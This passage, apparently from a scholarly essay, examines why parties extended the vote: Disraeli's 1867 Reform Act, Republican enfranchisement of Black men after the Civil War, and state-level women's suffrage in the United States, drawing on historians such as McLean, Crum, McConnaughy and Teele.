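The resolutions failed in February 1867, as did a hastily drafted bill with a £6 threshold for the vote, which ministers reportedly approved in ten minutes. The cabinet then decided to drop the threshold. Lord Cranborne, a future prime minister, resigned with two colleagues. He had studied the figures and concluded that Disraeli's plans would give the vote to far more poor men than Disraeli assumed.

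Disraeli introduced the new bill on 18 March. Any man who had occupied a house in a borough for two years could vote, whatever the house was worth, if he was personally liable for the rates and had paid them. Rates were local property taxes that paid for poor relief. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Disraeli gave these figures for men who occupied houses in the boroughs of England and Wales:

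| Position before the reform | Men |
|---|---|
| Already qualified to vote | 644,000 |
| Not qualified, but paying their own rates | 237,000 |
| Not qualified, with a landlord who paid the rates | 486,000 |
| All male householders | 1,367,000 |

Only the 237,000 would qualify at once. To balance them, the bill also offered votes based on property or education. Anyone who paid £1 a year in direct taxes would get a vote, and a borough householder who also paid his rates would get two. People with £50 in government funds or a savings bank would qualify, as would clergymen and university graduates. Disraeli's estimates for these provisions in the boroughs add up to about 305,000 votes, though some would have gone to men who already had one. Carlisle concludes that the bill would have enfranchised slightly more men than Gladstone's, but fewer from the working class.

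Disraeli declined to say how many of the men who qualified would actually vote, telling the House that ministers should not "act the part of electioneering agents." However, he had asked the party's agents for such advice in 1858.

### Compounding

The 486,000 were compounders, tenants who paid their landlord one sum for both rent and rates. The landlord then paid the rates to the parish, usually at a discount, which was about 25 percent under an Act of 1850, and the parish had fewer small debts to collect. But officials compiled the electoral register from the list of ratepayers, which named the landlord rather than the tenant. In the London parish of St Giles in 1865, only five of the 4,921 compounders whose homes were valuable enough to meet the old £10 test had the vote.

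Under Disraeli's bill, a compounder could ask to pay his own rates and so claim a vote, but this was difficult. In a parish that charged two shillings in the pound, the full rate on a cottage with a rateable value of £5 was ten shillings, but the landlord paid a discounted seven shillings and sixpence. A tenant who claimed a vote had to find the full ten shillings himself, often in a lump sum, and then persuade his landlord to reduce the rent. Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a Liberal backbencher, thought this would also select the wrong men, because landlords would push tenants who never paid into claiming and discourage reliable ones to keep the discount.

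The rules also varied from town to town. Manchester and Rochdale used compounding, but Liverpool and Oldham did not. The 1850 Act applied throughout 58 boroughs and in some parishes of another 98. Two men with identical houses and incomes could have different voting rights because their parishes collected taxes differently. Gladstone complained that the bill let parish meetings decide who could vote for Parliament.

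This made it very hard to predict how many men an amendment would admit. MPs had a rough idea of the number of compounders. Hansard records that in May one MP put it at 476,593, close to Disraeli's figure. But McLean notes that no central records of ratepayers or compounders existed, so MPs could not check such totals. They also had to guess how many men had lived in one place long enough, how many would pay on time, and how many the parish officials would leave off the register by mistake. An amendment that changed a £5 rental line to a £5 rateable line, or two years' residence to one, could admit or exclude thousands of people without anyone knowing how many.

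### How the safeguards disappeared

The Liberals could defeat the government whenever they voted together, so Disraeli had to keep them divided. He resisted Gladstone's amendments and threatened that the government would resign if they passed, but he often gave way to other Liberals. James Clay, a radical MP and old friend of Disraeli's, told Liberal colleagues that they would get a better reform from the Conservatives than from their own leader.

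In April Gladstone supported a plan for a new fixed line, under which occupiers of property below a certain value would neither owe rates personally nor vote, and all those above it would have equal access to the franchise. Radicals who wanted household suffrage would have had to give up votes that the Conservative bill offered, at least in principle. Some refused to support the line, and Gladstone had to drop it. On 11 April, according to Hansard, Disraeli said he would listen to any proposal that respected two principles, personal payment of rates and "adequate residence". An amendment then cut the residence requirement from two years to one, and the government accepted it.

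On 17 May Hodgkinson proposed to abolish compounding in parliamentary boroughs. Every occupier would then have to pay his own rates, and could vote if he did. The amendment fully followed Disraeli's principle that voters must pay their own rates, but made it useless as a restriction. Carlisle reports estimates that the amendment alone enfranchised about half a million men.

Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment that evening without consulting the cabinet. Hansard records that Gladstone had already spoken at length in its favour, so it doesn't quite fit the frequent account of Disraeli in 1867 as accepting anything that did not come from Gladstone. Gladstone offered to give up his demand for a fixed line if the government agreed, and warned of continued opposition inside and outside Parliament if it refused. Radicals would also have found the amendment hard to vote against, so by rejecting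 it Disraeli would have risked reuniting the Liberals around their leader.

Disraeli told the House that the abolition of compounding had been part of his original scheme, but Hugh Childers, a Liberal MP, pointed out that neither of the government's bills that year had included it. Disraeli also tried to put abolition in a separate bill and carry on with the reform as before. He may have hoped to get credit for agreeing to abolition while delaying it, but he also had a practical reason to separate the two, because abolition would disrupt many local Acts and existing leases. A revised version of the measure eventually went into the Reform Act.

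The government had already dropped the second vote for taxpayers, and now it dropped the special votes for education and savings. The table compares the main provisions of the Liberal bill, the Conservative bill and the final Act.

| | Liberal bill, 1866 | Conservative bill, March 1867 | Act, August 1867 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borough householders | £7 in rent | any value, if they paid their own rates | any value, with compounding abolished |
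| Borough lodgers | £10 in rent | no vote as lodgers | £10 in rent |
| County tenants | £14 in rent | £15 rateable value | £12 rateable value |
| Votes for savings | yes | yes | no |
| Second vote for taxpayers | no | in boroughs | no |

Conservative MPs allowed this partly because they thought the bill still contained safeguards, and partly because they were enjoying a rare run of victories. In April, members of the Carlton Club, the party's London headquarters, toasted Disraeli as "the man who rode the race." Carlisle adds that MPs on both sides were tired, confused and afraid that deadlock would mean another expensive election. The Commons passed the bill on 15 July without ever voting on the whole scheme. Derby persuaded the House of Lords to accept it by threatening to resign, and it became law on 15 August.

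Abolishing compounding left poor tenants suddenly owing large sums, and one MP estimated that officials had issued 100,000 summonses for unpaid rates in his constituency, Hackney. In 1869 Parliament made compounding legal again, but counted the landlord's payment as the tenant's and required parishes to list the tenant's name. The requirement that tenants pay rates personally, which Disraeli had called essential to the bill, had lasted two years, but the tenants who gained the vote through it kept it.

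### The size of the change and the distribution of seats

Berlinski and Dewan calculate that the number of registered electors in England, Scotland and Wales rose by 97 percent between 1865 and 1868. It rose by about 152 percent in the boroughs and 47 percent in the counties. Over the previous six years the total had grown by only 7 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson's totals show a smaller increase, 80 percent, probably because they include Ireland, where a separate Act of 1868 added few voters.

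Most of the new voters lived in towns, where the Liberals were stronger, but the Conservatives had no seats to lose in boroughs that already elected only Liberals. They had more to fear from new voters in the counties, where the Act kept a property qualification high enough to exclude most labourers.

The party pursued its advantage more carefully in the distribution of seats. The historian K. Theodore Hoppen, whom Carlisle quotes, thinks Disraeli aimed "to construct a system in which Conservative voters counted for more." Disraeli's plan of March 1867 moved thirty seats, fifteen to counties, fourteen to boroughs and one to the University of London. Seven came from boroughs that were losing their MPs for corruption and had nobody left to defend them. The rest came from small boroughs that kept one of their two MPs. Gladstone's experience had shown the danger of threatening too many members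 at once.

The final Act moved 45 seats, 25 of them to counties and 19 to boroughs. Disraeli could defend this on principle, because the counties had large populations and few MPs. But it was also close to what he had recommended to Derby ten years earlier as a way to increase Conservative power.

Boundaries mattered for the same reason. Extending a borough into its suburbs took urban voters out of the county, much as the freeholder clause would have done in 1859. Disraeli appointed Conservatives as boundary commissioners, and McLean reports that they secretly showed their findings to the party's agents before Parliament saw them. The party could study the boundary changes using a map and a list of streets, but it had only a very rough national total for the Hodgkinson amendment.

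The House of Lords also added the limited vote. Several large cities would have three MPs, but each elector could vote for only two candidates. Lord Cairns, the Conservative peer who proposed it, hoped the party could win one seat in cities where it usually lost them all.

Suppose a city has three seats and 10,000 voters with two votes each, and that 5,500 of the voters are Liberals and 4,500 are Conservatives. If the Liberals spread their 11,000 votes evenly across three candidates, each gets about 3,667. Two Conservative candidates can get 4,500 each, so the Liberals would win only one seat. They would win two if they ran two candidates and conceded the third seat. With 6,500 supporters, the Liberals could give each of three candidates about 4,333 votes and beat the Conservatives, whose candidates could get at most 3,500 each. A party needs more than 60 percent of the voters to win all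 three seats, and it must organise them to spread their votes evenly.

The Liberals in Birmingham did both. Their local organisation divided the city into three parts and told supporters in each to vote for a different pair of candidates. Many historians have taken the Liberals' clean sweep as proof that the limited vote failed, but McLean points out that the party had more than two thirds of the vote. In March Disraeli had condemned a similar proposal, for three-member seats with cumulative voting, as "erroneous in equity," but he accepted the Lords' version in August.

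### What Disraeli was trying to win

One interpretation is that Disraeli expected working men to become Conservatives. Victorian writers such as Walter Bagehot explained the Act as part of a vision of "Tory Democracy", an alliance between the party and the conservative instincts of ordinary people. Berlinski and Dewan associate this view with the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb. In *The Politics of Democracy* (1966), she called the Act perhaps the decisive event in modern English history, and in *Commitment and Ideology* (1969) she defended her account against a rival historian, F. B. Smith.

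In July 1867 Disraeli told the Commons that the great body of the people would have more sympathy with Conservative values than a select class of skilled workers would, but by then he was defending a bill that was about to pass. In March he had proposed a much smaller extension, offset by extra votes for property and education. Those extra votes make little sense if he was confident that the new voters would support him. His party had also helped defeat three Liberal reform bills and three private motions to extend the franchise between 1851 and 1864. Some Conservatives reassured themselves that working men would not bother to pay their rates and so would never vote.

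Maurice Cowling's 1967 book on the passing of the Act concentrates on the struggle inside Parliament. In his account, Disraeli wanted to stay in office, keep the Liberals divided and deny Gladstone the leadership of a successful reform. This fits the letters of 1866 and explains why Disraeli could give up so many safeguards, since each mattered less to him than surviving the next division. It explains less well why the bill took the form it did, because Disraeli could have tried to beat Gladstone with some other measure.

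Saunders fills part of that gap by starting twenty years earlier. After repeated failures to agree on a figure, a franchise based on paying rates seemed to offer the lasting settlement MPs wanted. It also appealed to many of them morally, because they believed that a man who paid his own rates was thrifty and independent. Saunders thinks Disraeli also had a larger party aim. The Conservatives had opposed the 1832 reform and acquired a reputation for distrusting the people, which a second Liberal reform would have confirmed. By passing a broader bill themselves, they could present their party as national and popular.

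This is an electoral aim, but it doesn't require the new voters to vote Conservative as a bloc, because existing voters might also think better of the party. Saunders is careful not to apply the point too far down the party's ranks. Many Conservative candidates promised "judicious" reform in the 1850s and 1860s, but the promise committed them to nothing, and most still opposed a lower borough qualification.

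McLean asks how the House that rejected a moderate bill in 1866 could accept a more radical one in 1867. If MPs cared only about how far to extend the vote, and each had a preferred point on a line from less to more, a majority that preferred no reform to a small one should also have preferred no reform to a large one. McLean answers that other questions divided MPs differently, such as who would govern, whose seat would disappear and whether the franchise should rest on rent or rates. He considers Disraeli a master of "heresthetics", a word the political scientist William Riker coined for the skill of turning a losing position into a winning one by changing the questions on which people divide.

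This is convincing as an account of the session. The number of MPs who wanted radical reform hadn't grown much in a year, but Conservatives who would have rejected household suffrage from Gladstone accepted it from Disraeli. McLean also extends the argument to the following years, when Disraeli made the British Empire a new dividing line in politics and gave the party a reason to hope for urban votes. The evidence for a plan in 1867 is weaker. Disraeli took little interest in the Scottish and Irish reforms of 1868, although both affected seats in the same Parliament, and McLean doubts that Disraeli understood how many people his concessions would enfranchise.

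The evidence that Disraeli aimed to win the parliamentary session is much stronger than the evidence that he aimed to win new voters. His private letters discuss how to divide the Liberals. He might have hoped that new voters would be grateful, but he accepted half a million of them in one evening without asking his agents how they would vote, which suggests he wasn't relying on their support.

The two aims were still connected, because the party that controlled the bill also drafted the redistribution of seats and chose the boundary commissioners. The Conservatives had seen in 1866 that if they did not pass a bill, the Liberals would try again with their own franchise and plan for seats.

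## Republicans and the vote for Black men, 1865 to 1890

In March 1867, the month Disraeli introduced his bill, the United States Congress ordered a far more sudden expansion of the vote. According to the political scientist Richard Valelly's *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America* (2016), about 0.5 percent of the country's Black men could vote in December 1866, and 80.5 percent could a year later. Valelly thinks this is the only time American parties have attempted strategic enfranchisement on such a scale, and McConnaughy also treats this case as the leading example.

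After the Civil War ended in 1865 with the Confederacy defeated and slavery abolished, President Andrew Johnson wanted to bring the Southern states back into the Union with white electorates. Valelly argues that this would have revived the Democrats as a national party and confined the Republicans to the North. Abolition increased the threat to Republicans because the Constitution had counted only three fifths of enslaved people when dividing House seats among the states, and formerly enslaved people would now be counted in full. A state with 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved people had counted as 420,000. It would now count as 500,000, with a claim to 19 percent more seats, even if no Black man there could vote.

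Congress first tried to penalize states that denied men the vote. The Fourteenth Amendment, which it proposed in 1866, reduces such states' share of House seats. Most Republicans were not yet willing to require Black suffrage, but the party's Radicals were, and that autumn's elections strengthened them. Congress then passed the First Reconstruction Act, which made votes for Black men one condition of readmission for ten of the eleven former Confederate states. (Republicans in Tennessee, the eleventh, had extended the vote themselves.) The army registered the new voters, and the Act barred many former Confederates from helping to choose the conventions that would write new state constitutions. Black Southerners formed political clubs and travelled to the polls in groups, sometimes armed.

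### What the Republicans knew and feared

Strategic enfranchisement requires an electoral incentive, the capacity to pass the law and information about how a group will vote. In 1867 the Republicans had good reason to expect Black support. They had fought the war that ended slavery and had passed a Civil Rights Act, and Black organisations had endorsed them. By 1869 they also had election results. The legal scholar Travis Crum (2020) points out that the new Southern voters had overwhelmingly supported the party, which expected this to continue. Republicans could therefore see how some Black men voted before deciding whether to enfranchise the rest, an opportunity few parties get.

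Some Republicans publicly predicted how Black men would vote. In arguing for a national suffrage law in 1869, Senator Charles Sumner and Representative George Boutwell, both from Massachusetts, listed how many Black men it would enfranchise and said they would vote Republican. *Rewarding Loyalty and the Fifteenth Amendment* (Crum 2024) quotes Senator Henry Corbett of Oregon, who called Black voters "pretty much the only people" in the reconstructed states who were loyal. These statements date from before the new votes were cast, and similar evidence is largely missing for Disraeli.

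The incentive came from the presidential election of 1868. Ulysses S. Grant, the Union's most famous general, won by less than expected. McConnaughy notes that Grant's margin was under 3 percent in California, Connecticut and Indiana, and that he lost New York, New Jersey and Oregon. Black Southerners' votes gave him his lead in the national popular vote. The border states, which had kept slavery but stayed in the Union, were also closely divided, and many Black men there could not vote.

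Republicans had more than the two thirds of each chamber needed to send a constitutional amendment to the states. McConnaughy puts them at three quarters of the House and nearly four fifths of the Senate. Crum, in *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment*, counts 173 of the 226 representatives then seated and 57 of 66 senators, a larger share of the Senate than McConnaughy gives. On Crum's figures, if everyone voted and every Democrat opposed the amendment, the party could lose the votes of 22 of its representatives and 13 of its senators and still succeed. But it had to act quickly, because when the debate began in January 1869, the sitting Congress had two months left and the Democrats had gained eleven House seats for the next one.

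The result was the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids the federal government and the states to deny the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude." The strategic account explains the amendment less well than it explains the Reconstruction Act. McConnaughy argues that Northern Republicans were interested in Black suffrage because Black votes would hurt Southern Democrats, but Black Southerners could already vote by 1869. The amendment's new voters lived in seventeen Northern and border states, and much of the North had few of them.

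Suppose the Republicans lose a Northern state by 1,500 votes out of 100,000. The amendment then adds 2,000 Black voters, 95 percent of whom vote Republican, and the party wins by 300. But if 200 white Republicans, fewer than one in 200 of the party's existing voters, switch to the Democrats in protest, it loses by 100.

Historians have disagreed about which region mattered more. According to Crum, John Mabry Mathews argued in 1909 that Congress mainly wanted a new basis for controlling elections in the South. Congress had made the readmitted states promise not to disenfranchise Black men, but it was unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise. William Gillette argued in the 1960s that moderate Republicans wanted first to enfranchise Black men in the North and only then to protect those in the South. Gillette correctly identifies the voters the amendment added, but the party had many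 more votes to lose in the South, where a Democratic state government could undo the Reconstruction Act.

### Avoiding another round of referendums

Most Northern state constitutions limited the vote to white men, so changing the rule usually meant a referendum, and white voters usually rejected the change. Iowans voted against Black suffrage by about nine to one in 1857. In the autumn of 1865, Black suffrage won 44.8 percent of the vote in Connecticut, 45.6 percent in Wisconsin and 45 percent in Minnesota. Seven states and two territories held referendums between 1865 and 1868, and *The Quest for Black Voting Rights in New York State* (2018) counts defeats in seven of the nine. The exceptions were Iowa and, at the third attempt, Minnesota, which both had very few Black residents.

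Minnesota's Republicans won the 1868 referendum on Black suffrage by changing the ballot. They put the question on the general party ballot at the presidential election, and 97 percent of voters answered it. Two other questions, on a separate ballot, drew less than 70 percent. The Minnesota Historical Society's *African American Suffrage in Minnesota, 1868* reports that nearly 40,000 of Grant's almost 44,000 supporters voted for Black suffrage, which passed with nearly 57 percent of the vote. About one Grant voter in ten did not vote for the measure but still voted for him, which suggests that voters could oppose Black suffrage in a referendum without deserting the party over it.

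The national Republican Party took a cautious position in its 1868 platform, which said that Congress should guarantee Black suffrage in the South but that the loyal states should decide for themselves. According to *Fifteenth Amendment (Framing And Ratification)*, Black men could vote in only twenty of the 37 states in January 1869. Within months of the election, the Republicans gave up their promise to let the loyal states decide.

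The Fifteenth Amendment let Republicans enfranchise Black men in the North without asking the Northern voters who had kept refusing. Ratification required 28 states, three quarters of the total, but each legislature could approve it by an ordinary vote. Seventeen Republican legislatures were still in session in March 1869 and could act before their next elections. Six reconstructed Southern states ratified freely, and Crum calculates that the amendment would have failed without them. Congress made ratification a condition of readmission for four others. By helping to elect these Southern legislatures, Black voters there also helped to enfranchise Black men in the North and the border states. Ratification was complete in 1870.

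Northern voters could still punish the politicians who backed the Fifteenth Amendment. New York's Republican legislature ratified it in 1869, and Democrats won control of the legislature that autumn.

The wording also shows whom the Republicans were willing to leave out. Radicals wanted to ban literacy tests and property requirements and to protect the right to hold office, warning that states would otherwise find new ways to exclude Black men. Some also wanted to include women. But Republicans disagreed over whether to interfere with Rhode Island's property requirement, which applied only to naturalised citizens, most of them Irish Catholics. By one estimate, it left only about one in twelve foreign-born adults able to vote.

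West Coast Republicans opposed any wording that might enfranchise Chinese men. The 1870 census counted only 290 native-born Chinese American male citizens in California and three in Oregon, and Chinese immigrants could not naturalise under federal law. But nearly 37,000 adult Chinese men lived in California, and these Republicans feared that Congress would one day make them citizens. Corbett, who praised the loyalty of Black voters, warned that Chinese suffrage would bring "pagan institutions." It is hard to separate electoral calculation from prejudice in speeches like this.

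### Commitments older than the calculation

Northern legislators argued about Black suffrage long before Republicans needed Black votes, and electoral motives explain those arguments poorly. In *The People and the Party*, David Bateman (2016) compares the disfranchisement of free Black Americans before the Civil War with attempts to exclude Irish Catholics in the United Kingdom and workers in France. He argues that party leaders were responding to activists and organised groups in their own coalitions more than calculating electoral gains.

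The voting records of American legislators also point to organised pressure. Between 1785 and 1821, Jeffersonians, the forerunners of the Democrats, cast 40 percent of their votes in favour of Black suffrage, and their Federalist rivals cast 45 percent. Between 1830 and 1860, support fell to 12 percent among Democrats but was 45 percent among Whigs, 57 percent among Republicans and 84 percent among third-party members.

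The size of a district's free Black population did not help predict how its legislator voted, though it should have if a search for Black votes had caused this division. The closeness of the district's elections did not help either. Support was higher where the antislavery Liberty and Free-Soil parties had done well, and lower where more people were enslaved. Legislators may have been responding to antislavery campaigners or to a less hostile public in the same places. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both, legislators were responding to people who already had the vote.

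Politicians sometimes considered how Black men would vote. One Ohio Democrat objected to Black suffrage because, he said, every Black man in the state was a Whig and the Whigs already had too many voters. Rhode Island's Whigs dropped their opposition to Black suffrage in 1843 to win the Black community's support against a rebellion. But national party leaders generally discouraged Black suffrage because it could offend far more white voters than it could gain Black voters. At Minnesota's constitutional convention in 1857, a Republican told furious colleagues that they should put the word "white" into the constitution for the party's sake. He promised to campaign afterwards to have voters remove it.

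This history helps to explain how the party was able to act in 1869, when about 150 House Republicans had to support a measure that many of their constituents had rejected. Black and white abolitionists had spent three decades persuading politicians that denying the vote to free Black men helped to sustain slavery. By the time the party needed Southern votes, many of its legislators had already publicly supported Black suffrage. The electoral danger explains why the party acted when it did, but it might have split over the measure without the abolitionists' campaign. In McConnaughy's terms, the abolitionists' programmatic demand helped the party to pass a strategic reform.

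Scholars also disagree about Republicans' motives after the war. Mark Graber's *Punish Treason, Reward Loyalty* (2023) contends that the Republicans of 1866 cared more about protecting themselves and white people like them than about protecting Black Americans. Crum accepts that the party's ideals and interests overlapped, but objects that Graber's account ends too early. In its first session, the Congress elected in 1864 tried to admit Colorado and Nebraska even though both excluded Black voters. Their admission would have given Republicans extra seats. Some months later Congress tried again, this time requiring both to enfranchise Black men. Johnson vetoed both bills, and Congress overrode the Nebraska veto.

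Nebraska had a tiny Black population, so the condition brought Republicans almost no votes and is hard to explain as a search for new voters. They may have accepted it partly because refusing would have looked inconsistent when they were about to demand Black suffrage in the South.

LaWanda and John Cox (1967) made a related argument against Gillette in *The Suffrage and Republican Politics*, holding that Republicans acted from conviction despite the risk of a white backlash. The referendums show that the risk was real, and Radicals such as Sumner had supported Black suffrage from the start of Reconstruction, when it was least convenient. Moderates, however, declined to require it in 1866, confined the requirement to the South in their 1868 platform and accepted it nationally after a close election. The Radicals kept pressing the proposal out of principle, but the amendment also needed the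 votes of moderates, whose timing closely followed the party's interests.

### When Southern votes became less useful

At first the Republicans protected the Black voters they had enfranchised. In 1870 Congress set up the Department of Justice, partly to defend Black voting rights, and the federal government suppressed the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation that had spread across the South. But white Southerners attacked Black voters in election riots across the Deep South between 1874 and 1876, and fighting in Arkansas and Louisiana approached civil war.

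Black men continued to vote and hold office in the South after 1877, and Democrats took decades to push them out. The usual account dates the end of federal protection to 1877, which Valelly thinks makes the collapse too sudden. Three Southern states had disputed results in the presidential election of 1876, and South Carolina reported a turnout of 101 percent. According to History News Network, Republican leaders promised that federal troops would stay out of Southern politics, and Democrats let Rutherford B. Hayes become president.

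Democrats could also weaken Black votes without preventing anyone from voting. Crum (2024) finds that in the 1870s and 1880s, Republican-run Southern states drew districts that gave Black voters influence, while Democratic-run states packed Black voters into a few districts or spread them thinly across many.

These losses gave the Republicans a reason to intervene again, because Southern Democrats were winning House seats through violence and fraud. The Federal Elections Bill of 1890 would have had federal judges supervise House elections. The House passed it, but Democrats delayed it in the Senate, and several Republicans from western silver-mining states then helped them set it aside.

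Valelly gives two reasons why the party did not try again. First, Republicans were gaining voters and seats in the North and in newly admitted western states, which made up for their losses in the South. Then, in 1893 and 1894, the Democrats repealed most of the laws that had protected Black voters, so a new attempt would have had to start almost from nothing.

Suppose a party holds 155 of 330 House seats, 11 short of a majority, and protecting Southern voters would win it 15 more. Protection would then give it control of the House. But if the party first gains 25 seats in the West, it already has a majority with 180. The 15 Southern seats would then only guard against losses elsewhere, while protecting the voters who could supply them would take as much effort as before.

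The Republicans' effort therefore followed their need for Southern seats, as the electoral account predicts. But Black votes had become less useful to the party partly because Democrats had used violence and fraud to suppress them, so this suppression also contributed to the party's retreat. The case does not show that a more principled party would have succeeded, because White Southerners fought Black suffrage as a threat to their power and would have done so whatever the Republicans' motives.

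Supreme Court rulings also affected Black men's ability to vote. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), the Court struck down two sections of the main enforcement law. It did uphold the convictions of white men who had attacked a Black man for voting in a congressional election, in *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884). But in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), it accepted a literacy test and a poll tax (a fee for voting) because neither mentioned race.

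By then Southern Democrats were turning from violence to law to keep Black men from voting. They combined such tests and taxes with whites-only Democratic primaries, which usually decided elections in the region. Grandfather clauses excused men from the tests if their ancestors had been able to vote. Black voting in the former Confederacy fell to almost nothing, and many poor white men lost the vote too. The Fourteenth Amendment's penalty should have reduced these states' seats in the House, but neither party applied it.

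Voters, as well as Democratic legislators, decided on disfranchising measures. Gray and Jenkins (2024) study thirteen referendums on such measures in Southern and border states. Republicans had used state legislatures to get around hostile white electorates in the North, whereas many of the measures that made the Fifteenth Amendment ineffective in the South went to a popular vote.

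## Women's suffrage in the American states

When Congress debated the Fifteenth Amendment, Republicans already knew how Black Southerners had voted in 1868, but politicians considering women's suffrage had much less evidence of how women would vote. Women made up about half of every class and religion, and the economists Sebastian Braun and Michael Kvasnicka argue in *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (2010) that no group of men stood to gain much more than another from enfranchising them. The historian Rebecca Mead writes in *How the Vote Was Won* that the reform roughly doubled a constituency and that nobody could predict the new voters' choices beforehand.

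A party could gain from women's suffrage even if every wife supported the same party as her husband, provided it was better than its rival at getting its female supporters to the polls. Suppose 480 men vote for a party, 520 vote for its rival, and each man has a wife who agrees with him. If all the women vote, the party loses by 80 votes instead of 40. But if 60 percent of its own supporters' wives vote and only 45 percent of the rival's do, it wins by 768 to 754.

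American women campaigned for the vote from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920 (Mead, 2018, *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States*). Western states were the first to enfranchise women. By 1919, 29 of the 48 contiguous states had done so, according to Braun and Kvasnicka (2011), although some, such as Illinois, let women vote only in certain elections.

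| Years | States and territories that gave women the vote |
|---|---|
| 1869–1870 | Wyoming, Utah |
| 1883 | Washington (a court later struck the law down) |
| 1893–1896 | Colorado, Idaho, Utah again |
| 1897–1909 | none |
| 1910–1914 | Washington again, California, Arizona, Kansas, Oregon, Illinois, Montana, Nevada |
| 1917–1919 | seventeen more, mostly in the Midwest |

In a history available as Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, the suffrage leaders Carrie Chapman Catt and Nettie Rogers Shuler counted 480 campaigns over forty years to persuade state legislatures to hold suffrage referendums. These campaigns produced only seventeen referendums, in eleven states. Women won two, in Colorado and Idaho. Catt and Shuler noted that in both states the parties had split and each faction had endorsed suffrage.

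### Competition and a broad movement

Teele argues that politicians extended the vote to women when they faced strong competition and had reason to believe they could win women's votes. A suffrage movement could give them that reason because its members knew what women wanted from government and its local branches could help a party reach women after the reform.

For *How the West Was Won* (2018), Teele collected decisions on women's suffrage by legislatures in 45 states between 1893 and 1920. Legislatures were more likely to support suffrage where political competition was stronger and where the suffrage movement was stronger, and Teele describes both as robust predictors. She attributes the West's early lead to its fluid party politics and relatively strong suffrage organisations.

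Close elections and an organised women's movement lead to suffrage reform only in combination. A party that wins every election has little reason to look for new voters, however many women march. If elections are close but women are unorganised, a party may want their votes but not know how to win them.

In *Remember the Ladies*, her chapter on the United States, Teele stresses the breadth of the suffrage movement, which she traces through the growing membership of a large non-partisan organisation. Race and class made a broad movement hard to achieve. In *Forging the Franchise*, Teele argues that suffragists, like politicians, wanted to enfranchise women who shared their political preferences. Where political divisions were too deep, some women who favoured suffrage in principle campaigned against it.

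A non-partisan movement, though, does little to show a party that it would gain supporters. McConnaughy argues that activists must be openly partisan to attract a party's help, unless politicians already associate their group with that party. Some suffragists tried this. In a speech from about 1892, *Woman Suffrage and the Republican Party*, Abigail Scott Duniway of Oregon told Republicans that women had been loyal to their party. Oregon's women did not gain the vote until about twenty years later.

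Teele's argument can still hold despite this objection if politicians believed women would vote on particular issues. Each party could then hope to win women's votes by taking up those issues, and a non-partisan movement could tell both parties which issues mattered to women. But this makes it less clear why one party would expect to gain more than its rival.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the western movement was. Braun and Kvasnicka cite the economist Grant Miller, who found similar suffrage membership in the West, where the movement was most successful, and the South, where it was least successful. Catt and Shuler placed the strongest organisations in the East. Miller's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Teele's account, because Democrats dominated the South and a movement there had few close contests to exploit. The East is harder to explain on her account, because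 it had strong organisations and some competitive states but adopted suffrage late.

Legislative support is also an imperfect measure of whether politicians wanted women to vote, because legislators could support the reform while counting on a referendum to defeat it, as usually happened until 1910. Teele's data are therefore better evidence of what made legislators willing to support suffrage publicly than of what made them want women's votes.

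### Farmers, unions and third parties

McConnaughy thinks legislators mostly yielded on women's suffrage to people who could already vote, which she calls programmatic enfranchisement. Her 2013 book, *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America*, traces successes and failures in the states to suffragists' alliances with farmers' organisations, labour unions and third parties. In a later summary for Good Authority, she argues that the National American Woman Suffrage Association had to learn to work with these groups.

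An alliance with suffragists needed to offer both sides something. A new party usually lacked money, experienced candidates and campaign workers, and suffragists could supply some of these. Unions and farmers' groups could reach a wider audience for their own causes, and a union with women members could also keep their loyalty by campaigning for women's suffrage. McConnaughy doubts that token endorsements achieved much.

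Suffragists could try to convince legislators one by one that women deserved the vote. Some legislators had wives or sisters in the movement, and personal appeals could produce a sponsor for a bill. But most state legislators served only a term or two, so suffragists had to start again with their successors. Pressure from a union or a farmers' organisation could remain effective after an election because the new legislators needed the same voters.

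### Colorado and the Populists

Colorado's men rejected women's suffrage in 1877 and approved it in 1893. By then, the state had a strong Populist Party, which represented indebted farmers and miners and wanted the government to coin more silver. Erstwhile's *A History of Populism in Colorado from the Colorado Encyclopedia Project* (2017) explains that the older parties were not yet firmly established in such a new state. Voters often knew their representatives personally and cared less about party labels.

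In Colorado, the Populists gave suffragists a platform and introduced the suffrage bill, while the Republicans were divided, according to Alexander Street's *Why Did Colorado Suffragists Fail to Win the Right to Vote*. A Populist governor, Davis Waite, proclaimed the result of the referendum. Suffragists also had help from the Knights of Labor, a national workers' organisation, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, as the journalist Minnie Reynolds described in her September 1893 article *The Chance in Colorado*. Reynolds handled the suffragists' press campaign and reportedly won the endorsement of three quarters of the state's newspapers. She later ran for the legislature as a Populist.

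Economic trouble strengthened the alliance's appeal. According to History News Network, the financial panic of 1893 and the end of federal silver purchases sent Colorado's economy into a steep decline, and suffragists linked their cause to the distress. Voters who blamed the two older parties had a reason to listen to a third, whether or not they had strong opinions about women's rights.

This is close to what McConnaughy expects, because organised voters and a third party supported suffrage. But the Populists may also have wanted women's votes. Alexander Street's editors observe that suffrage suited the party's slogan of "equal rights for all" and offered a new party a way to gain more loyal voters. That motive is plausible, but it is the editors' interpretation, not a Populist forecast of how women would vote.

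In McConnaughy's theory, a third party that wins office can also carry out its own programme, so the Populists' leading role doesn't contradict it. The Republicans were divided, and their votes would be a better test of the two theories. The votes would support McConnaughy's theory if the Republicans who backed the bill came from districts where they were losing voters to the Populists. Teele's theory would explain the split better if those Republicans expected women to vote for them.

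### Illinois and the Progressives

Illinois suffragists had brought bills to the legislature for years. The Jane Addams Papers Project's *A Reasonable Request* describes an earlier session in which they had little hope of amending the state constitution and worked mostly for bills to let women vote in local elections. *What the Progressive Party Means to WOMEN*, an article in the Jane Addams Digital Edition, describes how they lost faith in the "old way" of presenting their cause to each legislature and asked individual candidates to pledge support before an election. They now expected a distinct advantage from legislators elected on a Progressive platform that promised suffrage.

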